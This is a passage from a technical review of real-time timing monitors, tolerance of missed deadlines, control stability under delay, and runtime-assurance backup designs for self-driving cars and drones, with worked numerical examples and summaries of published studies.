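The monitor divides the chain into segments. Some segments run from when a computer receives a message to when it publishes a result, and others cover the transfer over the network. Each segment has a deadline, and the sum of the deadlines cannot exceed the time limit for the whole chain.

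Within a computer, the programs share the start time of each segment, and a timer raises an alarm if the result is not ready by the deadline, even if the result never arrives. Across the network, the receiver cannot observe when a message leaves, so it calculates the next deadline from the previous message's timestamp. With a period of 120 ms and 15 ms allowed for the transfer, if one message is sent at 0 ms, the next must arrive by 135 ms. The two computers need synchronized clocks for this.

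The alarm starts a routine that runs at the highest priority. The routine either provides a usable substitute for the late result or cancels the segment's output, which stops later programs from using old data. The routine takes time to run, so the alarm has to go off slightly before the segment's deadline.

The monitoring added at most 86 microseconds to a communication event, less than a thousandth of the chain's period. Peeck and colleagues did not report how often the monitor missed a violation or raised a false alarm.

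Another monitor, TILDE, follows individual messages through ROS 2 software. According to *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026), TILDE publishes a tracking message alongside each ordinary one to record which inputs led to which outputs. It can therefore check the age of the data and detect missed deadlines while the car is driving, but the extra messages add overhead.

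### When the programs are closed to inspection

Monitors like these need access to the programs, which suppliers may not allow. *Runtime verification of cause–effect latency in black-box systems* (Shin, 2026) presents a method that uses only the times when each task sends its output. It works backwards from the latest output to find the oldest sensor reading that output could be based on.

One of Shin's examples has three tasks and a current time of 16 ms, if we take its time units as milliseconds. The last task sent outputs at 11 and 15 ms. It must have read the input for the second output after sending the first, so at 11 ms or later. The middle task's last two outputs before 11 ms came at 5 and 10 ms, so it read the input for the 10 ms output at 5 ms or later. The first task's last two outputs before 5 ms came at 2 and 4 ms, so the sensor reading dates from 2 ms at the earliest. The method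 therefore estimates a delay of 14 ms, while the true delay is 11 ms.

Shin proved that the estimate is never too short if each task runs periodically, finishes within its period and reads the newest data available, and if messages arrive instantly. ROS 2 programs that process queued messages in order may not read the newest data. When messages back up, a task reads older data than the method assumes, and the true delay can exceed the estimate.

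In 9,000 simulated runs, the estimate was 54% too long on average and about 200% too long at worst. The error averaged more than 100% when tasks worked for a tenth of their period, and about 6% when they worked for nine-tenths. A busy task has to start soon after its previous output, which leaves little doubt about when it read its input.

A second step checks whether the chain is fast enough. It calculates the delay that a chosen share of runs, such as 95%, should stay below, and passes the chain if that delay is within the required limit. In 10,000 artificial cases, the rate of wrongly passing a chain never exceeded 1%, and the rate of wrongly failing one was about 2% to 5%.

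These rates are probably too favourable for real driving. The artificial delays followed a normal distribution, which the method assumes, while real delays often include a few very long ones. Most of the cases were also clearly above or below the limit. Even when a chain correctly passes at 95%, one run in 20 can be late. If the chain runs ten times a second, that is one late result every two seconds on average.

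Shin also applied the method to a self-driving system built by several companies and institutes, checking 39 chains against a limit of 0.5 s. When the team deliberately overloaded the server, the estimated delay rose sharply in the chains that included localization and stayed the same in the others. Checking all 39 chains took about 134 ms of computing for each second of data.

The monitor processed data in one-second batches, so it could take more than a second to report a fault. A car at 130 km/h travels 36 m in a second. The method is therefore more useful for finding slow chains during development, or gradual deterioration in service, than for triggering an emergency stop.

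### Predicting a missed deadline

A monitor can also raise an alarm before the final deadline if an intermediate task starts so late that the rest of the chain is unlikely to finish on time. Toba and Azumi calculate each task's latest acceptable start time from how long the remaining tasks usually take.

In one example, the whole chain of tasks must finish by 100 ms. The last task takes 15 ms in 72% of runs, 20 ms in 18%, 25 ms in 8% and 30 ms in 2%, so its start time determines the chance of finishing on time.

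| Last task starts | Chance of meeting the deadline |
|---|---|
| By 70 ms | 100% |
| After 70 and by 75 ms | 98% |
| After 75 and by 80 ms | 90% |
| After 80 and by 85 ms | 72% |
| After 85 ms | 0% |

An earlier method assumed that every task takes its worst-case time, so it would raise an alarm for any start after 70 ms. If designers accept a 95% chance of success, the newer method raises an alarm only for starts after 75 ms. For tasks earlier in the chain, it combines the run-time distributions of all the tasks still to come.

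The car's designers do this calculation in advance. It took less than 40 seconds for a system with 100 tasks, about as many as Autoware has. While driving, the car only has to compare each start time with a stored threshold.

Toba and Azumi tested the method in simulation on randomly generated task networks, with run times modelled on measurements of Autoware. The table shows how much earlier the method gave warning than a check at the end of the chain did.

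| Required chance of meeting the deadline | Average gain in warning time |
|---|---|
| 100% (worst-case times) | 302 ms |
| 99% | 229 ms |
| 95% | 198 ms |
| 90% | 183 ms |

At 99%, the method predicted almost every missed deadline. At 90%, it failed to predict up to 5% of them but raised fewer false alarms. At 95%, more than 80% of all its predictions were correct at every load level, and the average gain of 198 ms equals 3.3 m of travel at 60 km/h.

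The method treats the tasks' run times as independent. If a crowded scene slows all the tasks, a chain that is already late may be more likely to miss its deadline than the method calculates.

### Alarms that come too late or too early

Yano and Azumi describe why the alarm threshold is hard to choose. An alarm that comes too late leaves no time for a safe response, while one that comes too early makes the car switch to emergency mode unnecessarily.

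The fault-tolerant time interval, the time between a fault and the harm it could cause, limits how late an alarm can be raised. If a fault can cause harm after 500 ms and the response takes 300 ms, the alarm must come within 200 ms of the fault. If the detector cannot reliably distinguish real faults from harmless delays that quickly, designers need a faster response or a better detector.

False alarms are a bigger problem on the road than in these simulations, because missed deadlines should be rare in a well-designed car, whereas Toba and Azumi overloaded the computer to make them common. If a chain runs ten times a second and the detector raises a false alarm in one run in 10,000, the car makes 3.6 needless emergency stops an hour. If a deadline is actually missed once in 100 hours, there are 360 false alarms for every real miss. To limit false alarms to one in 1,000 hours, the detector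 could raise one in only one run in 36 million.

Designers can reduce the harm from false alarms by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. A car might slow down slightly when a missed deadline becomes likely, and begin an emergency stop only when several results are late. In 2026, Toba, Azumi and Sanjoy Baruah published another method, which uses variable probability thresholds. Yano and Azumi still consider it an open problem to build a detector that covers whole chains, uses little computing time and is ready for production cars.

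### Timeouts in a drone's autopilot

The PX4 autopilot uses a different timeout for each kind of lost data. The table lists the usual defaults, which operators can change, and how far a drone flying at 10 m/s travels before each timeout expires.

| What stops arriving | Timeout | Distance at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Stick commands from the pilot | 0.5 s | 5 m |
| Signal from an onboard companion computer | 1 s | 10 m |
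| Measurements that correct position drift | 5 s | 50 m |
| Connection to the ground station | 10 s | 100 m |

The timeout for stick commands is short because the drone keeps following the last command until the timeout expires. If the pilot was flying towards a wall when the link failed, the drone continues towards it for half a second. Losing contact with the ground station is less urgent when the drone is following a route stored on board.

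The companion computer, which typically handles cameras and route planning, has to signal at least twice a second that it is still running. If it communicates through ROS 2, it sends this signal separately from its target positions or velocities. A faulty program could therefore keep sending the signal after it has stopped calculating new targets, the same weakness as the car's heartbeat has. Programmers can prevent this by having the program send the signal only when it has a new target.

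When a drone loses satellite positioning, it can estimate its movement from its motion sensors for a while, but the error grows quickly. A constant acceleration error of 0.1 m/s² shifts the estimated position by 1.25 m in five seconds. That shift may be acceptable over an open field but not between warehouse shelves.

Gyroscopes and accelerometers need much faster checks because stabilization depends on them. Many flight controllers carry two or three of each, and PX4 can switch to another if one stops sending data. It also treats a sensor as faulty if its reading stays exactly the same for too many samples in a row. Real readings always contain some noise, so an unchanging value suggests the sensor has frozen, even if new messages keep arriving.

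PX4's estimator also predicts each satellite position reading from the drone's previous motion and, by default, rejects a reading more than five standard deviations from the prediction. This catches sudden jumps, but readings that drift slowly can stay within the limit and pull the estimate off course.

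## Keeping control when some computations arrive late

A vehicle does not always need to make an emergency stop when a computation is late. If one steering command in a 30 ms control loop misses its deadline, the car can usually keep the previous command for another 30 ms and correct the resulting small error with the next one. To rely on this, designers need to know how much lateness the loop can tolerate, what the vehicle should do in the meantime, and how to correct for old data.

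### Delay and the stability margin

A correction that comes too late can make a car or drone swing further instead of steadying it. Control engineers express this lateness as an angle, with 360 degrees for one full swing. For a swing that repeats *f* times a second, a delay *L* causes a phase loss of:

phase loss = 360° × *f* × *L*

Very fast swings do little harm because the loop responds to them only weakly. The crossover frequency, at which the loop's response is as strong as the swing itself, matters most. The phase margin is the extra phase loss at this frequency that would keep the swing going indefinitely.

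Suppose a steering loop has a crossover frequency of 1 hertz and a phase margin of 50 degrees. A delay of 100 ms uses up 36 degrees of that margin, and a delay of 139 ms makes the loop unstable. A loop that corrects twice as fast, with the same phase margin, becomes unstable at 69 ms. Gentler corrections therefore let a loop tolerate more delay, but the car follows bends less closely.

Missed updates have a similar effect. Holding a command constant until the next update adds an effective delay of about half the update interval, or 15 ms in a 30 ms loop. If the loop regularly missed two updates out of three, the interval would be 90 ms and the added delay 45 ms. The extra 30 ms would reduce the steering loop's phase margin by another 11 degrees.

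*A Simulation Evaluation Suite for Robust Adaptive Quadcopter Control* (2025) includes a test that finds this limit by increasing the delay until a simulated drone fails. One controller followed a circular path with a delay of 60 ms and became unstable at 70 ms. The limit depends on the controller, the path and how much tracking error the user counts as a failure.

### Limits on missed deadlines

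The phase margin describes a constant delay, but delays from late computations are usually occasional. The weakly-hard model covers these by allowing at most *m* of any *K* consecutive computations to miss their deadline. With *m* = 2 and *K* = 10, at least eight of any ten consecutive updates arrive on time, but the two misses may come in a row. In a 30 ms loop, this leaves 90 ms between updates. During that time, a car at 20 m/s travels 1.8 m on a single command.

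To prove that a loop stays stable under such a limit, engineers calculate how much an error grows or shrinks in each cycle. Suppose an on-time update halves the error and a late one multiplies it by 1.5. If at most one of any two consecutive updates is late, the worst pattern alternates on-time and late updates, and the error shrinks to 75% of its size every two cycles. If two of any three consecutive updates may be late, the error can grow by 12.5% every three cycles, and the loop is unstable.

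A real loop has several linked quantities, such as position, heading and the last command, so engineers use a matrix for each outcome instead of a single number. *Control-System Stability Under Consecutive Deadline Misses Constraints* (Maggio, Hamann and colleagues, 2020) connects limits on consecutive misses with the joint spectral radius, which is the fastest average growth per cycle that any permitted pattern can produce. If this radius is below 1, every disturbance dies out. In the simple example, it is 0.87 with one late update in two and 1.04 with two in three.

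*Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (Vreman, Pazzaglia and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to any combination of such limits. They represent the permitted patterns as a network in which every path is an allowed sequence of on-time and late updates. The extension also covers computations that finish late but still deliver a usable command.

A simpler rule is to treat a control loop that misses *m* updates in a row as one that runs *m* + 1 times more slowly. Hawila, Cucu-Grosjean and Ben Amor applied this rule to a model of the PX4 drone autopilot in *Period Assignment for Real-Time Cascade Control Tasks Under Stability and Schedulability Constraints*. The model stayed stable with updates up to about 80 ms apart for rotation rate and attitude, and up to 120 ms apart for position. A rotation-rate controller that runs every 15 ms can therefore miss four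 updates in a row, since the gap between updates is then 75 ms, provided the other controllers are on time.

The rotation-rate loop tolerated gaps of 750 ms when analysed alone. Adding the two outer loops cut this to about 80 ms, so engineers have to analyse nested loops together. The modelled drone corrected slowly. For a tilt error of 10 degrees, its attitude controller commanded a rotation of only 10 degrees per second. A more agile drone would probably tolerate only much shorter gaps.

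The rule can also be too optimistic because it assumes that misses recur in a regular pattern. In *Stability and Performance Analysis of Control Systems* (2021), Vreman, Cervin and Maggio examined a controller that balances a pendulum upright. The system was stable under some combinations of misses and on-time updates if they repeated exactly, but the team could not guarantee stability when the number of misses varied from one burst to the next.

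### Stable but unsafe

A stable car eventually returns to its course, but it may leave its lane first. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues therefore calculate how far a vehicle can stray from the path it would have followed if every computation had finished on time, in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*. They tested the method on a model of a small racing car with a 20 ms control loop. They measured deviation as a combination of sideways position and heading, and set a safety limit of 0.01.

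| Misses allowed in a row | Joint spectral radius | Largest calculated deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.944 | 0.0070 |
| 2 | 0.959 | 0.0169 |

The car is stable in both cases, but the method proves only the first safe. The second might be safe too, because the calculation overestimates the deviation. Over 100 cycles there are about 10³⁰ sequences of on-time and late updates, too many to check. The method therefore checks every permitted sequence over 16 cycles, encloses all the states the car could have reached in a simple shape, and continues from that shape. The overestimate arises because the shape also contains states the car could never reach.

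Testing only a few sequences can instead underestimate the largest deviation. In another of the team's examples, the largest deviation was 0.048 across two randomly chosen sequences and 0.316 across a larger sample.

Designers can also use these limits to let controllers take turns on a shared processor, if each can safely skip some updates. Xu and colleagues found safe schedules even for sets of controllers that would need more than 100% of the processor's time to meet every deadline.

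All these guarantees depend on the software staying within its limit. A crowded junction can slow many cycles in a row. Vreman and colleagues cite an industrial survey in which some systems lost more than ten consecutive updates. In a 30 ms loop, ten misses in a row leave 330 ms between updates. The proofs also use linear models, which describe a car or drone well only near its normal operating conditions, so they may not hold for a skidding car or a drone that has tipped far over.

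### What to do after a miss

When a new command is late, the vehicle can hold the last one, apply zero or follow a stored plan. Vreman and colleagues compared holding with zero on a real pendulum whose controller ran every 10 ms. They made the controller miss 20 updates in a row and repeated the test 500 times for each strategy. The table shows the peak of a measure that combines errors and control effort, as a multiple of its normal level.

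| Command during the misses | Late computation abandoned | Late computation allowed to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Last command held | 33.8 | 44.0 |
| Zero | 4.0 | 3.7 |

Holding the last command was much worse because an upright pendulum is unstable, and a constant push drives it further from balance. By contrast, in simulations of more than 130 stable industrial processes, holding led to faster recovery because the disturbances changed slowly and the old command kept counteracting them. In both cases, the choice of command mattered more than whether the late computation could finish.

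When a steering command is late, whether a car should hold its last steering angle or straighten its wheels depends on what it was doing. In a steady bend with a radius of 200 m, a car at 20 m/s needs a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s². If it straightens its wheels, it strays by less than 1 cm in 90 ms but by 1 m in a second, whereas holding the steering angle would keep it in the bend. If the last command was a brief correction of the same strength on a straight road, holding it for a second would push the car 1 m sideways.

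For a drone, zero has to mean no turning correction, because zero thrust would make it fall. Holding a strong correction is also dangerous. *Actuator-Aware Observer Inputs for Cascade ADRC of Quadrotors Under Rotor Lag* (2026) models a 468 g drone whose strongest roll command produces a roll acceleration of about 41 rad/s². If the drone held that command for 90 ms from rest, it would tilt by almost 10 degrees and be rolling at more than 200 degrees per second, ignoring the time its rotors need to change speed.

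A stored plan avoids both problems as long as the surroundings don't change. If the planner computes a path for the next three seconds and its next result is half a second late, the control loop can still follow the bend or end the correction at the right moment. The loop has to keep measuring the car's motion, because a gust or a slippery road can make the car leave the stored path. The plan contains no response to a pedestrian who stepped out after the planner computed it.

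### Correcting for the age of the data

Software can reduce the effect of a known delay by predicting the present from old measurements. Xu and colleagues describe this for a controller whose new command takes effect partway through each cycle:

*x*ₖ₊₁ = Φ*x*ₖ + Γ₁*u*ₖ₋₁ + Γ₀*u*ₖ

*x* is the vehicle's state, such as its position and speed, and Φ describes how the state would change without any command. The previous command *u*ₖ₋₁ acts until the new command *u*ₖ takes over for the rest of the cycle. The delay determines their weights, Γ₁ and Γ₀. The controller can use the last command it sent to predict the vehicle's state when the new one takes effect.

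The prediction also has to allow for slow actuators. In the 468 g drone model, a rotor needs 30 ms to complete 63% of a change in speed. After 5 ms, the assumed measurement delay, it has completed only about 15%, so a predictor that assumed the full change would overestimate the drone's response.

Predictions of other road users' motion are less reliable because their next move is unknown. If the car ahead starts to brake at 6 m/s² just after a sensor reading, a prediction based on constant speed is wrong by 3 cm after 0.1 s, 75 cm after 0.5 s and 3 m after 1 s. The error grows with the square of the delay, so prediction works well only for short delays.

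An unknown delay can be worse than a long but known one. If the software assumes a delay of 100 ms and the true delay is 200 ms, a car at 20 m/s is 2 m further along the road than predicted. Designers can avoid this error with logical execution time, which keeps the delay fixed. They can also calculate each delay from timestamps, which requires accurate clocks.

#### Late sensor readings

Readings from different sensors arrive with different delays, so software should apply each one to the moment the sensor took it. Suppose a drone flying at 10 m/s receives a satellite position that is 100 ms old. If the software treats it as current, it pulls the estimated position back by 1 m. To avoid this error, the software can store recent estimates and motion readings, correct the estimate from 100 ms ago, and replay the motion since then to update the current estimate.

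PX4's estimator uses a version of this method. It estimates the drone's state at a slightly earlier time, so that slower readings have time to arrive, then uses the latest motion readings to bring the estimate up to the present. Operators set the expected delay for each sensor. If the true satellite delay is 200 ms but the setting is 100 ms, the estimated position of a drone flying at 10 m/s is still 1 m behind.

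#### Plans that start in the future

A planner that needs 150 ms should start the new plan from where the car is expected to be when the plan is ready, which at 20 m/s is 3 m further along the current path. If planning takes 250 ms instead, the car will already be 2 m past that point, and the control loop will have to join the new path partway along. The steering command could then jump if the old and new paths differ.

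#### Wider safety margins

When prediction is uncertain, the vehicle can keep a greater distance from obstacles. If the data have age *A*, the obstacle's speed is uncertain by *w* and it can accelerate at up to *a*, a simple safety margin is:

margin = fixed margin + *wA* + ½*aA*²

If the safety margin around a pedestrian starts at 0.3 m and grows to cover a speed uncertainty of 0.5 m/s and an acceleration of up to 2 m/s², it is 0.36 m when the data are 0.1 s old, 0.8 m at 0.5 s and 1.8 m at 1 s. With a 1.8 m margin, the car may no longer fit through an ordinary gap and would then have to slow down or stop.

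Some drone controllers use fixed margins instead. The simulated drone in *Escape-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Quadrotor Safety under Body-Rate Limits* (2026) has a control delay of 0.1 s. Its controller treats every obstacle as 0.35 m larger than it is and keeps another 0.15 m in reserve. At 5 m/s, a drone covers the combined 0.5 m in 0.1 s, so the margin could absorb at most one further unexpected delay of 0.1 s.

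A controller can be mathematically safe with almost no margin. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) tests a filter that changes a drone's commands only when they would lead to a collision. In simulation, the smallest distance from the safety boundary was between 0 and 1 mm. At 1 m/s, a delay of one millisecond could use up that margin. Tight acceleration limits can also leave the filter with no command that satisfies all its conditions.

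### Drones that fly with slow computations

Flight experiments show how a drone can use a slow planner without losing its balance. *Stream Function-Based Navigation for Complex Quadcopter Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) treats the drone's path around obstacles like the flow of a fluid. In simulation on a laptop processor, each calculation took between 0.1 and 0.7 s, with an average of 0.37 s. The researchers then flew a small drone with a lidar around real stationary obstacles. A Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, ran the navigation software, while a separate flight controller running PX4 kept the drone stable.

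At 1 m/s, a drone moves 0.37 m during an average calculation and 0.7 m during the longest. That may be acceptable near a wall, which doesn't move, but a person walking towards the drone at 1.5 m/s would come another metre closer during the longest calculation.

The choice of sensor can shorten the delay in reacting to moving obstacles. *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (2026) divides the delay between first detecting an obstacle and sending an avoidance command into the time to process one radar frame and the time to decide that the drone must dodge. A camera needs several images to estimate an obstacle's speed, but radar directly measures speed towards or away from the drone. If a camera takes 30 pictures a second and the software needs three, waiting for the second and third takes 67 ms, during which a ball thrown at 10 m/s travels 0.67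 m.

### Usable answers before the deadline

Software can also avoid missing a deadline by delivering a less accurate result. An anytime algorithm quickly finds a usable answer and improves it until the deadline. A planner might first find a rough path that avoids every obstacle and then make it smoother. If time runs out, the car follows the best path found so far. The method fails if the planner has no usable path by the deadline, and a coarse first search may miss a narrow gap that a finer search would find.

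A typical neural network produces no output until it finishes, so a car may need several networks with different run times. *D3* (Gog, Kalra and colleagues, 2022) compared two pedestrian-detection networks. The faster one detected a pedestrian from 40 m away and the slower, more accurate one from 72 m. At 7 m/s, the car needed 7.7 m to stop with the faster network and 11.1 m with the slower one. If a pedestrian stepped out 10 m ahead, only the faster network would let the car stop in time.

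At 17 m/s, the car needed 43.4 m to stop with the faster network, which was longer than that network's detection range. With the slower network, the same difference in response time gives a stopping distance of about 52 m, well within its 72 m detection range. A fixed deadline that suits one of these speeds is therefore wrong for the other.

Gog and colleagues built a system that adjusts the deadline to the car's speed and the movements of other road users. It divides the total time among the tasks, and each task runs the most accurate method that usually finishes in its share. If a task still misses its deadline, a separate routine immediately supplies a substitute, such as the previous plan shifted to the car's current position. The team compared four ways of running the same driving software over 50 km of difficult simulated traffic.

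| How the software ran | Collisions |
|---|---|
| At fixed intervals based on worst-case run times | 78 |
| Each task when its inputs arrived | 36 |
| With the best fixed deadline | 34 |
| With deadlines that changed with the scene | 25 |

Most of the improvement came from no longer reserving the worst-case time for every task. Changing the deadlines with the scene prevented nine more collisions than the best fixed deadline, a difference small enough that chance could explain part of it. Only the detection network changed with the deadline in this test, so adapting more tasks might help more.

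Two scenes show the benefit more clearly. In one, a person stepped out from behind a truck while the car was travelling at 12 m/s. A 200 ms deadline prevented the collision. Longer deadlines left too little time to swerve, while a 125 ms deadline forced the car to use a network that did not detect the person until they were 12 m away. In the other scene, the car approached stationary traffic with a partly hidden motorcycle at the back, and it stopped more reliably with the slower, more accurate networks.

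The weakness of scene-dependent deadlines is that the software has to recognize the danger before it can shorten them. When the person appears from behind the truck, the car may already be running its slow network. *Energy-Efficient Adaptive System Reconfiguration for Dynamic Deadlines in Autonomous Driving* (2021) sets deadlines by speed and slows the processor to save energy when there is time to spare. Its method for changing deadlines prevents misses when the deadline gets longer, but a sudden hazard shortens the deadline.

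Running a fast network alongside the slow one reduces this problem but uses more computing power. Gog and colleagues' system can run both and use the fast result if the slow one is late. The SWIFT system, which pairs a small network with a large one, also keeps its fast network running all the time. If several deadlines pass without an adequate result, Gog and colleagues' design lets the car switch to a backup that brakes or pulls over.

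## Backup controllers and the manoeuvre to a safe state

If a computer keeps producing results late or fails outright, the car or drone needs a backup that can stop or land it without that computer. The backup can be simple, but it has to take over while there is still room to stop or land. The manoeuvre also has to suit the situation. In San Francisco in 2023, a robotaxi dragged an injured pedestrian along the road while moving towards a safe stopping place.

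### A complex controller with a simple backup

Runtime assurance lets a vehicle use software that nobody can fully verify, such as a neural network, by pairing it with simpler parts that engineers can verify. The best-known design, the Simplex architecture, dates from the 1990s. A complex controller normally drives the vehicle. If a monitor detects that the vehicle is close to danger, a switch gives control to a backup controller, which carries out a safe response. ASTM F3269, an industry standard first published for drones in 2017 and since extended to other aircraft, describes the same arrangement.

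*Certified Control* (2021) explains that this design is attractive for self-driving cars because the complex controller can contain neural networks while safety rests on the smaller, more conservative parts. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) argues that such designs become more important as controllers rely more on machine learning.

### When to switch

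The monitor has to distinguish a vehicle that is safe now from one that the backup can keep safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it meets every safety limit, and recoverable if the backup can keep the vehicle safe from then on. A car travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall 20 m away is in an admissible state because it has not hit anything, but the state is not recoverable because the car needs 33 m to stop when braking at 6 m/s².

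The backup must take over before the vehicle leaves the recoverable region. Designers add a margin because the monitor checks only at intervals and the switch takes time. A common method multiplies the fastest possible change in the vehicle's state by the length of one time step, and shrinks the recoverable region by that amount. The monitor switches to the backup as soon as the vehicle leaves the smaller region.

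For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the RSS rule for a safe following gap also gives the switching distance. Its response time becomes *T*, the longest total delay before the backup's brakes act, including the monitor's interval, detection and switching. The car has to switch before the gap *d* falls below:

*d* = *vT* + ½*aT*² + (*v* + *aT*)²/(2*b*)

Here *a* is the highest acceleration the faulty controller might command during the delay, and *b* is the backup's braking deceleration. The table applies the rule to a car travelling at 20 m/s with *a* = 2 m/s².

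| Total delay *T* | Switching distance, backup brakes at 6 m/s² | Switching distance, backup brakes at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 33.3 m | 50.0 m |
| 0.15 s | 37.4 m | 54.5 m |
| 0.5 s | 47.0 m | 65.4 m |

The calculation has to use the backup's braking strength, which may be lower than that of the normal brakes. In this example, weaker brakes add more to the stopping distance than half a second of delay does.

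A larger margin also makes the backup take over more often when nothing is wrong. A simple monitor that represents obstacles more coarsely than the main software may reject a safe path. The car also needs a stricter condition for returning control to the main software than for switching to the backup. If it switched both ways at the same distance, it could alternate rapidly between the two controllers.

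### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function expresses the remaining safety margin as a number, *h*, which is zero at the edge of the recoverable region. The controller may reduce the margin, but only at a limited rate:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

As *h* approaches zero, the permitted rate does too, so the vehicle never crosses the edge if the model is accurate. For the car approaching an obstacle, *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*). Substituting this into the condition gives the highest acceleration the car may use:

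*a* ≤ *b*(α*h*/*v* − 1)

With α = 1 per second, *b* = 6 m/s² and a speed of 20 m/s, the limits are:

| Gap to the obstacle | Margin *h* | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 26.7 m | 2 m/s² |
| 50 m | 16.7 m | −1 m/s² |
| 40 m | 6.7 m | −4 m/s² |
| 33.3 m | 0 m | −6 m/s² |

A filter based on this formula brakes the car gradually, whereas a Simplex switch applies the backup all at once. The margin has to allow for delay, as with the switching rule.

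Engineers can also use a barrier function as the switching rule in a Simplex design. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), rules that look only one control period ahead need very little computing time. Their guarantees depend on the quality of the barrier function, and a restrictive function makes the vehicle switch to the backup controller too early.

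### Checking each plan as the vehicle moves

Verifying a backup in advance limits designers to controllers simple enough to analyse. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes another approach, which assumes nothing about the backup and checks its planned path during operation.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proved that a design of this kind is safe. In each cycle, the monitor checks the complex controller's next command together with a sequence of backup commands that would follow it. If the whole sequence is safe, the vehicle carries out the first command and stores the rest. If the sequence is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the vehicle follows the more cautious backup commands stored from the last sequence that passed.

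The team applied the method to groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks. The networks sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the architecture prevented collisions. The proof depends on an accurate model of how the aircraft move. On a road, the monitor would also have to predict what drivers and pedestrians will do during the stored manoeuvre.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force already uses runtime assurance on F-16 fighters, with a human pilot as the complex controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System compares the aircraft's predicted recovery path with a terrain map. If recovery is about to become impossible, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot.

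By a rough calculation, an F-16 diving at 30 degrees and 250 m/s loses 125 m of height each second, and a 5 g pull-up takes about another 210 m. If detection and the roll take one second, the backup controller has to start at least 340 m above the ground. Each further tenth of a second of delay adds 12.5 m to that height.

The Air Force introduced the system in 2014 and credits it with saving more than ten pilots, including a student who lost consciousness in a hard turn in 2016. These saves are good evidence that a simple backup can work in service, but they don't show how often the system intervened unnecessarily. The task is also easier than driving in one respect, because the ground doesn't move and the aircraft carries a map of it.

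### Redundant parts and common causes

A backup controller can only help if it still has power, brakes, steering and sensors. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) examines a BMW design with a normal channel and a fallback channel that has its own sensors, computer and vehicle control. Both channels can brake and steer, but only the normal one can power the wheels, because a car that loses drive power can still coast to a stop.

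The BMW system has one normal mode and three fallback modes. The researchers verified the logic that chooses between them using model checking, in which a program explores the possible states of a design. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) proved that a similar concept with four levels of degradation meets five safety requirements. Such proofs can rule out errors in the switching logic, but they do not show that the sensors will detect a fault or that the backup brakes will work.

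Duplicate parts can also fail together.

| Part | Possible backup | Common cause that could disable or limit both |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | Second computer | The same software error |
| Power | Second battery and supply | A short circuit that spreads |
| Brakes | Second unit that can apply the brakes | Ice on the road |
| Steering | Second motor and controller | A jammed steering rack |
| Sensors | Another type of sensor covering the same area | Fog, dirt or a shared clock |

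Suppose each of two computers fails once in 10,000 hours, and the car needs 10 s to stop after the main one fails. If the failures are independent, the second computer fails during the stop about once in 36 billion hours. If 1% of the failures affect both computers, the car loses both once in a million hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driven ten hours a day, would reach a million hours in 100 days. Designers can therefore gain more from giving the two computers different software and separate power supplies than from adding a third identical computer.

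### Deciding which computer is in charge

A car with two computers needs a way to decide which one steers. *Resilience through Automated Adaptive Configuration for Distribution and Replication* (2025) models an Autoware-like system with a primary-backup scheme, in which one copy of each program is active and another can replace it. The scheme needs two copies to survive one crash, while a majority vote needs three. It assumes that messages arrive within a known time, because otherwise the backup cannot distinguish a crashed computer from a slow one.

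A broken link between two healthy computers causes a similar problem, because each stops receiving the other's heartbeats. Both may then take control and send conflicting commands, or both may stand down and leave the car without steering.

*Redundant Autonomous Driving System with Formally Verified Leader Election Algorithm* (Kambe, Kurihara and colleagues, 2025) describes TIER IV's algorithm for leader election, in which computers exchange messages to agree on which one is in charge. The algorithm handles any single failure, including a broken network link. The team formally verified that it never reaches a forbidden result, such as two leaders at once (safety), and that it eventually produces a leader (liveness).

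Formal verification is useful here because tests can cover only a few of the possible sequences of events. Ten messages can arrive in more than 3.6 million different orders. But a proof that the computers will eventually agree on a leader sets no time limit, and a car in a bend needs one within a fraction of a second. Kambe and colleagues therefore measured the election time in simulation and found it reasonable. Their car stopped within its lane in tests that included curves. The guarantee does not cover two failures at once, such as a dead computer and a broken link.

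Developers of Autoware have discussed how to build such switching into the open-source software. They plan to let each computer choose its own behaviour and report that behaviour's priority, which the system's designers set in advance. A separate switching function then connects the vehicle to the computer reporting the highest priority. The developers chose this design over a central supervisor that would make all the decisions, because it works with more types of hardware. Carmakers still have to supply the switching function, which must be extremely reliable because it can cut off a healthy computer.

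### Computing time for the emergency stop

The emergency stop needs guaranteed computing time because the fault that triggers it may also overload the computer. Programs may be restarting, old messages piling up and a stuck task occupying the processor. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that a Simplex design is safe only if the backup and the monitor run in every control cycle. An operating system crash can stop both, so the car also needs a copy of the stop software on another computer.

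Reserving enough time for the worst case would leave much of the processor idle. Yano and Azumi describe mixed-criticality scheduling, which reduces this waste. Suppose the emergency-stop software usually needs 5 ms in each 30 ms cycle but could need 12 ms. The scheduler normally lets other programs use the remaining 25 ms. If the stop software has not finished after 5 ms, the scheduler suspends less important programs and lets it run for up to 7 ms more.

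The stop software also needs the car's position when it takes over, so its position estimate must already be running. After that, dead reckoning becomes less accurate with each second. A car braking from 20 m/s at 2.5 m/s² takes 8 s to stop. In that time, a gyroscope error of 0.1 degrees per second moves it about 0.4 m sideways, half the room between a car of ordinary width and the edge of its lane. Braking at 4 m/s² cuts the drift to about 0.15 m but gives following drivers less time to react.

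### Stopping in lane, pulling over or driving on

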